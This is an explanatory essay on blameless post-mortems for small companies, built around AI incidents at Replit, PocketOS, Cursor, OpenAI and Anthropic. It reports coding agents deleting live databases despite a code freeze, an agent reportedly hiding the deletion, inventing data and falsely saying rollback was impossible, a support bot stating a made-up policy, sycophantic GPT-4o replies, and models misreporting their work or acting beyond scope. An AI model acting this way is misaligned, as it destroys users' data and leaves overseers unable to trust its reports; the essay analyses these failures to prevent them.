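In Etsy's *Blameless problem solving*, staff meet after a significant incident that surprised them, build a timeline together, work out the lessons and recommend changes. Each person involved explains what they did, what they expected to happen and what they assumed. PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem* advises asking how a mistake happened instead of who made it. "What did the screen show when you ran that command?" is more likely to draw out facts than "Why did you run it?", which invites a defence. bitmaybewise's *SRE book notes* points out that a company should also decide beforehand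 which incidents need a review, because people are reluctant to propose one for their own mistake.

### What happened at Replit

Replit's agent builds software from instructions in ordinary language, a practice called vibe coding. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. The agent deleted the database even though he had told it to stop making changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

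Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed in a post on X, reproduced by SFist (2025), that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, the one a live app uses. He called this unacceptable and acknowledged customers' frustration over code freezes, periods when nobody is supposed to change the software.

Other details come only from the customer. SaaStr says Lemkin gave eleven warnings in capital letters and that the agent tried to conceal the deletion. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, he also said the agent had earlier invented data and reports to hide bugs, and had misreported a software test. He posted screenshots of some of the agent's messages, but Replit does not seem to have confirmed these claims.

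Accounts differ on how the data was recovered. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune reports that he then recovered the data himself, while a *Fast Company* article quoted in blogs.ua.es' *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Both could be true, since Vanlightly says Lemkin used the rollback despite the agent's advice. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* still describes a deletion without rollback, perhaps because the agent's false statement had already spread.

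Masad promised a post-mortem, according to NDTV, but no public version seems to have appeared.

### The incident as a post-mortem

An outsider can still draft a post-mortem. It usually begins with a few standard entries. Google's example, reproduced in Medrano (2022), describes a 66-minute failure of an imaginary Shakespeare search service and opens with the date, authors, status, summary, impact and causes. For Replit, each entry also needs its source noted, because so much of the story comes from one side.

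The impact was the temporary loss of the contact records and the time Lemkin spent recovering them. It is unclear whether anyone outside SaaStr's team relied on the app.

For the timeline, TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* puts the fourth day of Lemkin's project on 13 July. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes Masad on when he got in touch. Only Particle News dates the recovery, in what appears to be a machine-written summary.

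| Date in 2025 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July | Lemkin starts the project | Inferred from his day count |
| 18 July | Lemkin posts that the agent has deleted the database during a freeze | His post |
| 18 July, morning | Masad sees the post and contacts him | Masad's statement |
| 19 July | Lemkin finds that the rollback works | Particle News only |
| 20 July | Masad announces repairs, a refund and a post-mortem | His post |

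Masad said in his statement that he learned of the deletion from a customer's public complaint, which suggests that no alarm had reached him first. Replit has not said whether it had such an alarm.

The largest contributing condition was the shared database. A Replit announcement quoted by PulseAugur says that its apps had previously used the same database for development and production, so an agent experimenting with an app could change its live data. Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a summary of a later Replit post, says sharing had made changes simpler. SaaStr accepts some responsibility for not realising how the databases worked.

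The freeze was also only an instruction in a conversation. SaaStr says there was no way to enforce it on Replit, so it depended on the agent obeying. A real freeze would have removed the agent's permission to write to the database.

Poor information could then have made a recoverable deletion permanent. According to LatestLY, Masad said the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation. Yet a rollback included database changes, according to a Replit guide quoted by The Stack. Neon, Replit's database supplier, says it typically kept the history for up to seven days, so Lemkin might have lost the data for good if he had believed the agent for longer than that.

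Replit may have recognised the danger about two months before the deletion. Plushcap summarises another Replit post, apparently from May 2025, that listed separate databases among the safety features Replit was introducing. If that date is right, reviewers should ask what delayed the separation and whether the people working on it could have warned customers in the meantime.

Lemkin limited the damage by testing the agent's claim instead of accepting it. Replit had also helped by keeping recoverable copies of the data and by introducing previews of earlier versions of an app, which it announced in its release notes for 16 May (Replit, 2025).

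Masad announced the first three actions below. The fourth is an inference from how he found out. The owners, deadlines and completion tests are illustrative.

| Action | Owner and deadline | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development data from live data | Database lead. New apps in one week, existing apps in two months | The agent's login cannot write to any live database |
| Make the agent consult Replit's documentation | Agent engineer. One week | The agent identifies the correct restore function in 50 test runs out of 50 |
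| Add a mode for planning without changes | Product manager. One month | Every attempt to change code or data in that mode fails |
| Alert staff to mass deletions by an agent | Operations engineer. Two weeks | A planted deletion in a test app reaches the engineer on duty within five minutes |

The last column matters because a change may reach some users long after it is announced. Replit launched separate databases in beta that month, and they are now its default. But in the forum thread *Development Database?*, a customer reported that the label "Development Database" had appeared above data that real users depended on. In August 2026, Replit still had a help page for checking whether a published app was sharing a development database. If the action's owner had closed it once new apps were safe, some old apps would have remained exposed.

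Replit has improved recovery as well. Replit's *Data recovery* says customers on its Core plan can return a live database to any point in the previous seven days, and Replit's *September 4, 2026* (2026) adds optional daily backups. It is less clear whether Replit can now enforce a code freeze. It later released its planning mode, but SaaStr objects that a mode for discussing code does not enforce a freeze on changing it.

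### When the model gets the blame

If a post-mortem concludes only that the model misbehaved, the startup can do little except rewrite the prompt or wait for a better model. Blaming the model can end an inquiry as early as blaming an engineer does, and it may be even more tempting because a model can't object and nobody's job is at risk.

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups on 24 April 2026 with one command to Railway, its hosting provider. The agent was running in Cursor, a code editor, and used Claude Opus 4.6.

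PocketOS had a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, and the agent was working there. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes why that did not help:

- The agent found an access token meant for a narrow purpose, but the token also allowed it to delete storage.
- Railway's interface carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation.
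- The backups were on the same storage volume as the data, so both disappeared together. The latest usable copy was months old.

Each of these conditions suggests a fix that would work with any model. A small company can give its agent a token that cannot delete anything, keep backups under a different login, and practise restoring them once a month. A separate test environment protects live data only if the agent's credentials are limited to that environment.

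The reviewers should ask the same questions about tests. Before releasing an agent with access to a database, a team could run it on a copy, declare a freeze, make some queries return nothing and check whether the agent runs a destructive command. Neither company has said whether it had such a test. If one exists and the agent passed, the reviewers should find out how the test differed from real use. If nobody had written one, they should ask who would have been expected to think of it. Either way, the team should add the incident to its regression suite.

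The model still belongs on the list of conditions, because changing it can reduce a risk. Mythos 5 attacked far more often than three other models in the same replayed test. Teams spare people from blame to get honest information from them, and criticising a model harshly doesn't put that information at risk. The people who need protection are those who chose the model, gave it a password or approved the launch.

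Unlike Replit's agent, Cursor's support bot caused harm in April 2025 without any dangerous permissions. Some customers were logged out when they switched devices. The bot falsely told them that a new policy limited each subscription to one device, and some people cancelled. Michael Truell, a co-founder, publicly corrected the answer and said the company would label its AI support replies. A backup could not have undone the harm, because customers had already acted on the false answer. Reviewers should ask why the bot could state a policy without a source, how customers could tell that no human had written the reply, and why nobody connected the complaints to a login fault sooner.

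### Why the model's explanation is weak evidence

When Lemkin questioned the agent after the deletion, it said it had "panicked" on seeing empty database queries and had broken his instructions. It called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had destroyed months of work. Tom's Hardware reports that, when asked to score its behaviour, the agent gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophe.

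These replies are poor evidence of what caused the deletion, even though they read like a confession. A language model writes such an explanation afterwards, mainly from the conversation and the question it was asked. It has no reliable record of the internal calculations that produced the earlier command. It could write "panicked" because people often describe their mistakes that way, even if nothing like panic happened inside the model.

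At least one of the agent's statements was wrong. It told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, but he then recovered the data. Its claim to have destroyed "months of work" is also doubtful, since he was only nine days into the project, although he may have collected some of the contacts earlier.

The wording of a question can also shape the answer. In another forum thread, *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a customer asked the agent whether it would consider its confusion a bug. It replied "You're absolutely right" and apologised. The customer may have been right, but an assistant that tends to agree with people might have given the same reply if they were wrong, so one conversation can't show whether they were.

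The PocketOS agent produced a longer confession, which Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) treated as a detailed analysis. The agent said it had violated every principle it was given. One of the rules it quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, but did not mention storage volumes. A reviewer who accepted the confession might conclude that the agent had ignored adequate rules, and overlook a possible gap in this one.

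Anthropic also relied too much on its models' own statements at first, but such statements are still useful leads. An engineer can check a claim like "The queries came back empty" in the database log, along with the exact command, the time, the login used and the text the agent had just read.

The team can then test the explanation by restoring a copy of the project to the moment before the deletion and running the agent from there 40 times with empty query results and 40 times with normal ones. Suppose the agent deletes the data in six of the runs with empty results and in none of the others. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, only about 3% of the time. This would be reasonable evidence that empty results contributed, and much better than the agent's description of panic. The main repair would still be to remove the agent's write access to live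 data, because that prevents it from deleting the data whatever the cause.

Reporters may prefer to focus on a model's confession. In July 2026, a developer lost data after Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one, and Antipov (2026) put the model's admission of guilt in the headline, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The article's summary mentions that the backups saved only part of the data and that the developer had given the model unrestricted permissions, which are more useful facts for a post-mortem.

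### Whether blamelessness removes accountability

The obvious objection to a blameless post-mortem is that someone should be held responsible for a deleted database. If a company blames every failure on the system, careless people can keep being careless, and colleagues who follow the rules may feel foolish. A customer who has lost data may also think that discussing contributing conditions lets the company avoid blame.

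Advocates of blameless post-mortems usually reply that people become accountable by explaining what happened and helping to fix it. Code for America calls this "forward-looking accountability". *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* reports that Etsy staff voluntarily emailed colleagues about their own errors so that others could avoid them. This suggests that people will admit mistakes when they feel safe, but it doesn't show that Etsy had fewer failures as a result.

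The reply works well for honest mistakes. It also leaves the company fully responsible to its customers, as Replit accepted when it offered Lemkin a refund, and gives named people duties they can fail to carry out. An engineer who helped cause an incident shouldn't lose a bonus for it, but one who promised a repair by Friday and has done nothing a month later has a performance problem that a manager should address.

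A blameless post-mortem works less well for deliberate or repeated misconduct. If somebody sells customer data, or knowingly turns off a safeguard for the third time, the company needs a disciplinary process that is separate from the review and, if possible, run by different people. Otherwise everyone at the next post-mortem will wonder whether what they say could be used against them. Reviewers should still ask how one person could turn off the safeguard three times.

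No company can promise complete protection to staff who speak in a post-mortem, because regulators and courts may want the document. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said he had contacted lawyers after the deletion. A startup that has harmed someone should get legal advice before the review, and should not promise staff confidentiality unless it knows it can keep that promise.

### When the founder made the decision

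In a company of twelve, the founder may have set the launch date, chosen the default settings and given the agent its password. The founder also decides everyone's pay, so an employee who says the launch was too early is taking a risk, even if the post-mortem is called blameless.

Founders still have good reasons to lead reviews, since they know why they made the decision and can pay for the repairs immediately. Masad announced several changes within two days, and waiting for a full review before separating the databases would have been a mistake. But once the chief executive has publicly explained a failure, staff may hesitate to suggest another cause. Crane wrote that the PocketOS deletion "isn't a story about one bad agent or one bad API" and attributed it to the whole industry. That is a better explanation than blaming the model, but an outside reviewer would probably also have asked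 why PocketOS's latest usable backup was months old.

When the founder's own decision is under review, the founder should therefore be a witness and somebody else should lead. For a minor incident, any employee who had no part in it can lead. People can learn to facilitate. Allspaw taught a course for facilitators at Etsy, and Etsy (2016) published its guide for others to use. For an incident that hurt someone, it would be better to choose someone the founder doesn't pay, such as an engineer from another startup who signs a confidentiality agreement. The two startups could do this for each other for free. An investor is a weaker choice, because staff may be as careful about what they say in front of an investor as in front of the founder.

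Suppose the founder of the invented pharmacy company skipped the red-team exercise and released the address-change tool on a Thursday because a large customer wanted it. A stranger then redirected someone's medicine. Like every other witness, the founder writes down what they knew that Thursday before hearing anyone else's account. In the meeting, the founder speaks last. The facilitator could write in the draft that one person was able to both set the launch date and cancel the test, and recommend that a second person approve any cancellation. The facilitator should not call the founder reckless. The founder can correct facts in the draft and add a written disagreement, but cannot delete a finding. If they reject the recommendation, the document includes their name, their reason and the date when the company will reconsider it.

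## OpenAI's GPT-4o update: testers' doubts overruled

In April 2025, OpenAI put an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, through its usual checks and released it despite doubts from some of its own testers. Within days the company withdrew the update because it had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision in unusual detail. The software developer Simon Willison, in a piece with the same title, compares OpenAI's account to a good post-mortem of an outage.

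### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback for two days and by Sunday had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which they say quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

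According to OpenAI, the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports from users, including one who told ChatGPT they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. The brief also describes people whose delusions ChatGPT encouraged, one of whom died, but it doesn't link those cases to this update.

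A startup can make repairs in the same order, starting with the prompt because it is quickest to change. It can restore an earlier model only if its supplier still offers one, so it should check that before each model change.

### The evidence before the decision

| Evidence | Result | Described by OpenAI as able to block a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evals of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | No |
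| Safety evals, mostly about harm by malicious users | No problem mentioned | Yes |
| A/B test with a small number of users | They seemed to like the update | No |
| Vibe checks by experienced staff | Some thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off | No |

None of OpenAI's pre-release evals measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy. Researchers elsewhere in the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process.

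The testers' warning was also too vague for the people who heard it to know what to fix. Nobody had asked the testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

### How several improvements can make a model worse

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI tests many such adjustments separately, then evaluates a model that combines them. Its early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial but may together have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

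OpenAI didn't publish the weight it gave each signal, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' ratings score the honest answer at 0.4 and the flattering one at 0.9. One change gives users' ratings 30% of the total weight. Another lowers the main signal's score for the honest answer to 0.7.

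| Version | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| With users' ratings | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| With the other change | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| With both | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one after either change alone, but it scores lower after both, and training then pushes the model towards flattery. Lambert (2025), who writes about how companies train models, adds in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that reinforcement learning tends to exploit whichever reward is easiest to raise. Lambert thinks OpenAI made its training more complicated faster than it expanded its evals.

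The system prompt may also have contributed. An OpenAI model designer, quoted by Georgetown Law, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. In its post-mortem, OpenAI mentions the prompt only as part of the fix.

Most startups don't train a model, but their prompt edits can combine in the same way. If one engineer at the pharmacy company tells the assistant to be warm and another tells it to be brief, the assistant might keep the reassurance and drop the correction. Testing each edit separately would miss this, so the team also has to test the exact combination it plans to release.

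### Why users' approval is a poor check on flattery

A high rating can be a sign of sycophancy, because people often like being told that they are right. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 Anthropic study, based on 266 common misconceptions, in which models trained to predict human preferences often favoured a well-written answer that agreed with the misconception over an accurate one. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, an AI researcher, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the question and rates the answer. That person already has an opinion and may like to see it confirmed.

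OpenAI had trained the model to earn more thumbs-up ratings, then included those ratings among its measures in the A/B test. A good result was therefore partly evidence that the training had worked, and much weaker evidence that the answers were good for users.

Users can also rate a conversation before the harm occurs, as with Fin's false promises of refunds. Average ratings can hide harm to a small group. If 20 of 10,000 conversations involve a person in crisis and all 20 go badly, a rise of one percentage point in approval among the others adds about 100 positive ratings, which more than offsets those 20.

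A better test varies the opinion the user states and checks whether the facts in the answer change with it. The Model Spec says they should not. The pharmacy company could write 20 questions about doses and ask each one three ways: neutrally, with the customer suggesting the correct dose, and with the customer confidently suggesting a dangerous one. The expert or a program would check whether all three answers give the same dose. A script could run these 60 conversations in minutes. The team could add a few in which a customer says they have stopped taking their tablets and feel wonderful.

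### A warning with no power to stop the launch

OpenAI's safety evals could block a launch, but it used its evals for hallucination and deception more to track progress. Testers could report that something felt wrong, but decision-makers could overrule them. OpenAI says it considered whether to withhold an update with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and launched it because users in the trial had responded well. It now calls this the wrong decision. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the evals and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks.

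The decision was easier to defend at the time than it looks now. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to consider, most of which looked good. He says that slightly odd models are common and that testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. Overruling them was a serious error if they rarely objected, but understandable if they had objected to every second update.

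OpenAI could have waited a day, asked the testers for the replies that bothered them most, and tried to reproduce the problem, rather than either launching the update or withholding it indefinitely. Public test sets for sycophancy already existed. They might have missed this kind of flattery, but delaying a personality update by a day would have done little harm.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to acting on qualitative signals or imperfect measurements of these problems, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations.

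These are the right fixes because they change what happens the next time a tester has doubts. But OpenAI's published list has no owners or deadlines, so outsiders can't tell whether the company finished them. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It also asked who had authorised the April release, which OpenAI left out of its post-mortem. A blameless review can omit the person's name, but it should identify their role, because otherwise nobody knows whose decision the new rule governs.

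OpenAI has since published more about its tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on deceiving users, obeying restrictions and simulated conversations about mental health. Sycophancy doesn't appear in the headings on safety and alignment, though OpenAI may test for it under another name. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has also asked Transluce, an independent evaluator, to look for gaps in its alignment evals.

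### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint of the *Wall Street Journal*'s report, gives two reasons from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. In internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

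GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing long tasks without help. Jain told CBS News, in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, that there is a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up at an obstacle. The model had improved on laziness but "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and honest reporting. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training.

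In both cases OpenAI had a model that was better in some ways and behaved worse in others. It launched the 2025 model, but in 2026 it gave the bad behaviour more weight than the improvements, as it had promised. The promise may not have caused that decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the company's stricter requirements to the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. The company was also facing a Senate hearing that week and a lawsuit from Florida's attorney general, who wanted a court to stop it deploying new models without outside safety checks.

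The 2026 decision was also easier, because the warning came from tests. In 2025 the test results looked good and only the testers were uneasy, and no public case shows what OpenAI would do in that position today. It is also impossible to tell how much harm GPT-6.1 Astra would have done, since the public never used it.

OpenAI's next release makes it harder to tell what standard a model must meet before the company releases it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evals but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI had shelved the model's predecessor partly because of a similar fault. The new model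 may still be much more honest than the shelved one, and OpenAI says it is investigating the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). But a limit written down in advance, like Microsoft's bug bar, would make it possible to tell whether OpenAI's standard had changed.

### A rule for a small company

OpenAI has a written chain of authority for the most severe risks, such as cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A company of twelve needs only a few sentences. The pharmacy company's release gate already covers failed tests, so this rule would cover doubts that no test supports:

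- The expert or the engineer on duty may stop any release. Anyone else may stop it by producing a conversation in which somebody could get hurt.
- The person who stops it writes one sentence about what seems wrong and attaches two replies as examples. They don't need a score.
- The release waits one working day while a colleague tries to turn the doubt into a test.
- The founder may then overrule a doubt about quality, with a written reason. If somebody could get hurt, a pharmacist from outside the company must also agree. Good user ratings are not enough.

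Testers should write down their verdicts before they see the scores, because good scores can lead people to ignore what they noticed.

### The cost of false alarms

Most objections under such a rule will probably be wrong. Suppose the pharmacy company releases once a week and 5% of its releases would do serious harm. Suppose also that its expert objects to 70% of the harmful releases and 10% of the harmless ones. In a year she would stop about five harmless releases and nearly two of the two or three harmful ones.

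Her objections are correct only about 27% of the time, but they can still be worth acting on. If a one-day hold is enough to find and repair the fault, it is justified whenever a harmful release would be worse for the company and its customers than about four days of delay. If every hold lasted 50 days, a harmful release would have to be worse than about six months of delay to justify the hold. The first hold should therefore be short, with a longer one only if the team finds something.

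The company will delay more harmless releases if more people can stop a release on a feeling. If any of three people could do this, and each independently objected to 10% of harmless releases, the company would delay 27% of them. The rule above therefore lets only two people stop a release without evidence of possible harm.

Delay also leaves customers with the old version's faults, as a freeze under an error budget does, so the team should try to ship urgent repairs separately. Tighter restrictions have drawbacks too. OpenAI accepts that its limits on GPT-6.2 block some legitimate security research, and Infobae reports that the models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. Competitors may also release models during a delay, as Anthropic did on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also says its separate pause in training its most capable models hurt its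 competitive position, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

The company can replace the invented percentages with its own by recording every objection, whether the founder overruled it, and what happened afterwards. It will learn whether the releases that went ahead did harm, but not always whether the ones it stopped would have. After a year, the founder would have some evidence about how much weight to give the expert when she says a version feels slightly off.

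## Anthropic's two post-mortems: evaluations that missed what users saw

OpenAI's own testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update before its release. Anthropic twice took weeks to confirm problems that its customers had noticed. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in the servers that run its models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published seven months later on 23 April 2026, covers changes to its coding agent.

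Both reviews are about quality, and neither describes anyone getting hurt. But Anthropic's tests missed faults that were intermittent, affected some customers much more than others, or appeared only in certain kinds of conversation. A dangerous fault could have any of these features. It might also last longer, because customers are less likely to notice a wrong drug dose than a decline in their coding agent.

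### September 2025: three overlapping bugs

On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long conversations. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the number of misrouted requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Some had many, because the system tended to keep sending a user's follow-up messages to the same server.

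On 25 August, a configuration mistake on other servers began to corrupt replies. Thai or Chinese characters occasionally appeared in answers to English questions, and obvious syntax errors appeared in code.

The third bug affected how the servers chose each token, the small piece of text that a model adds at each step. The model gives every possible token a probability, and the server picks at random from the most probable ones. In December 2024, engineers found that the server sometimes lost the most probable token, and they added a workaround. They later traced this to rounding. Two parts of the calculation used different levels of precision and could rank different tokens first. In late August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also hidden the fact that the server's shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes gave completely wrong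 results.

This fault came and went depending on what else the machine had been doing and whether engineers had debugging tools running. The engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. A startup could make such faults easier to trace by releasing a repair a week before removing the old workaround, so that if something breaks, the team knows which change to undo.

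### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic was already running benchmarks, safety evals and spot checks, and releasing changes to small groups first. These missed the bugs partly because, by its own account, it relied too heavily on noisy evals. A bug that affects few requests also barely changes an overall score. Suppose, for illustration, that a model passes 90% of test cases normally and 60% when requests go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by only 0.24 percentage points. At 16%, it falls by 4.8 points, which a large suite should detect, but only if test questions are routed the same way as customers' questions. Anthropic later promised to run its evals continuously on the systems that customers use, which suggests that it had not always done so.

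Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a syntax error can read the error message and fix the code, so a test that checks only the finished program records a pass. A pharmacy assistant that gives a wrong dose and corrects itself two messages later would pass a similar test, although a customer might have left before the correction. When a mistake could hurt someone, the grader should check every reply as well as the end of the conversation.

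Privacy rules slowed the investigation too. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, particularly ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so staff often couldn't see the replies people were complaining about. A startup with similar rules can put a button beside each answer that lets the customer agree to share the conversation with the team.

The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, and the reports looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, because they had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes.

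By contrast, several Claude models began returning errors on about 10% of requests at 17:23 UTC on 16 June 2026, and Anthropic posted a public notice six minutes later, according to its *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). The routing error affected a larger share of Sonnet 4 requests at its worst, but those customers received replies that looked normal.

### April 2026: three changes to Claude Code

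The three faults in the second review were in Claude Code, the software around the model. Anthropic took 47 days from the first change to resolve them all.

| Change | Shipped | Reversed or fixed | Days in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Older reasoning cleared after an hour's inactivity | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Length limits added to the prompt | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

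Reasoning effort controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. At high effort, it sometimes took so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was much faster on most tasks at medium effort and slightly less intelligent, so the company made medium the default and told users in a message inside the program. Most users kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, but many complained that the agent had become less capable. The tests had detected this loss, but Anthropic wrongly judged that users would accept it.

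The caching bug came from a change meant to save money and time. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also stores a temporary copy of each active conversation, called a cache, to make the next message cheaper to process. After an hour without activity, the copy expires and the system must process the whole conversation again. To reduce that work, the engineers decided to remove the older reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, the program removed it again at every later step. Claude kept working but increasingly had no record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic thinks the bug also used up customers' allowances faster, because each shortened conversation no longer matched the stored copy.

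The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic describes idle sessions as a corner case, but Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimates that he spends more time in sessions he has left for an hour or more than in new ones, and he had 11 of them open when he wrote. A team can check its logs to see how common a "corner case" is before deciding not to test it.

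The new line in the prompt set a limit of 25 words between tool calls, and of 100 words in the final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because its new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy, but it also applied to two older models. The change passed several weeks of internal testing. It shipped on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a customer who disliked the results could not tell whether the model or the prompt was responsible.

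During the investigation, engineers removed individual lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evals. One eval showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The same drop in two models is more convincing than a drop in one, because a team that runs enough evals will probably see one fall by chance. Anthropic withdrew the line immediately. The invented pharmacy company's 60-word limit had a similar effect, though its assistant left out the advice to ask a pharmacist.

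Worse code can also be less secure. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that Dave Kennedy, chief executive of TrustedSec, said his team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based partly on security flaws. She doesn't give his method. She also cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with about 30% for OpenAI's models. The older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%, so Veracode's figures show a difference between suppliers, not a decline that spring.

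### What the first review could have prevented

In September 2025, Anthropic made three main commitments. The table lists them beside the causes of the 2026 failures. Its verdicts are inferences from the two reviews.

| 2025 commitment | Lowered effort | Caching bug | Length limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evals that better distinguish working versions from broken ones | No, because tests had already shown the loss | Only if a test included an idle hour | Yes, since a broader suite later found the drop |
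| Continuous quality evals on live systems | Probably not | Only if they ran through the public version of Claude Code and included an idle hour | Only if they ran through Claude Code and were broad enough |
| Better tools for investigating user feedback | Might have led to an earlier reversal | Probably, since finding the cause took over a week | Possibly |

Anthropic's 2025 action items were mostly meant to prevent similar bugs on the platforms where it serves its models, which is where the failures had occurred. They didn't mention prompts, default settings or the way Claude Code manages a conversation. They may have worked on those platforms, since in April 2026 the company could immediately confirm that its servers were unaffected, although it doesn't say which checks it used. But its evals still couldn't detect changes that customers noticed.

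Narrow action items have the advantage that someone can finish them, unlike "Test everything better," which has no natural end. A startup can keep each item narrow and still ask, before the review ends, where else the same condition exists. Suppose the pharmacy company discovers that its assistant has been quoting an old leaflet for fever syrup. The underlying condition is that the assistant can use outdated information without anyone noticing. That could also happen with a customer's list of allergies or a recall notice, so each of those needs its own item, in addition to one for checking the dates of all the leaflets.

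### Which of the 2026 remedies a small team can afford

More of Anthropic's staff will now use the same version of Claude Code as the public, instead of the one for testing new features. A company of twelve can do this for free by having everyone use the live product for part of each week, but it helps only if they use it the way customers do. An engineer can check what happens after an idle hour with an ordinary software test that moves the program's clock forward by 61 minutes, sends three more messages and checks that the later requests still contain the reasoning they should. The test needs no language model to grade it, and its result wouldn't vary from run to run.

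Anthropic will also run a broad set of evals on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and restrict changes meant for one model to that model. A startup that uses one or two models can manage this, because it only has to run its existing regression suite before each prompt change. If it uses a cheap model for simple questions and a better one for difficult ones, it needs to run the suite on both.

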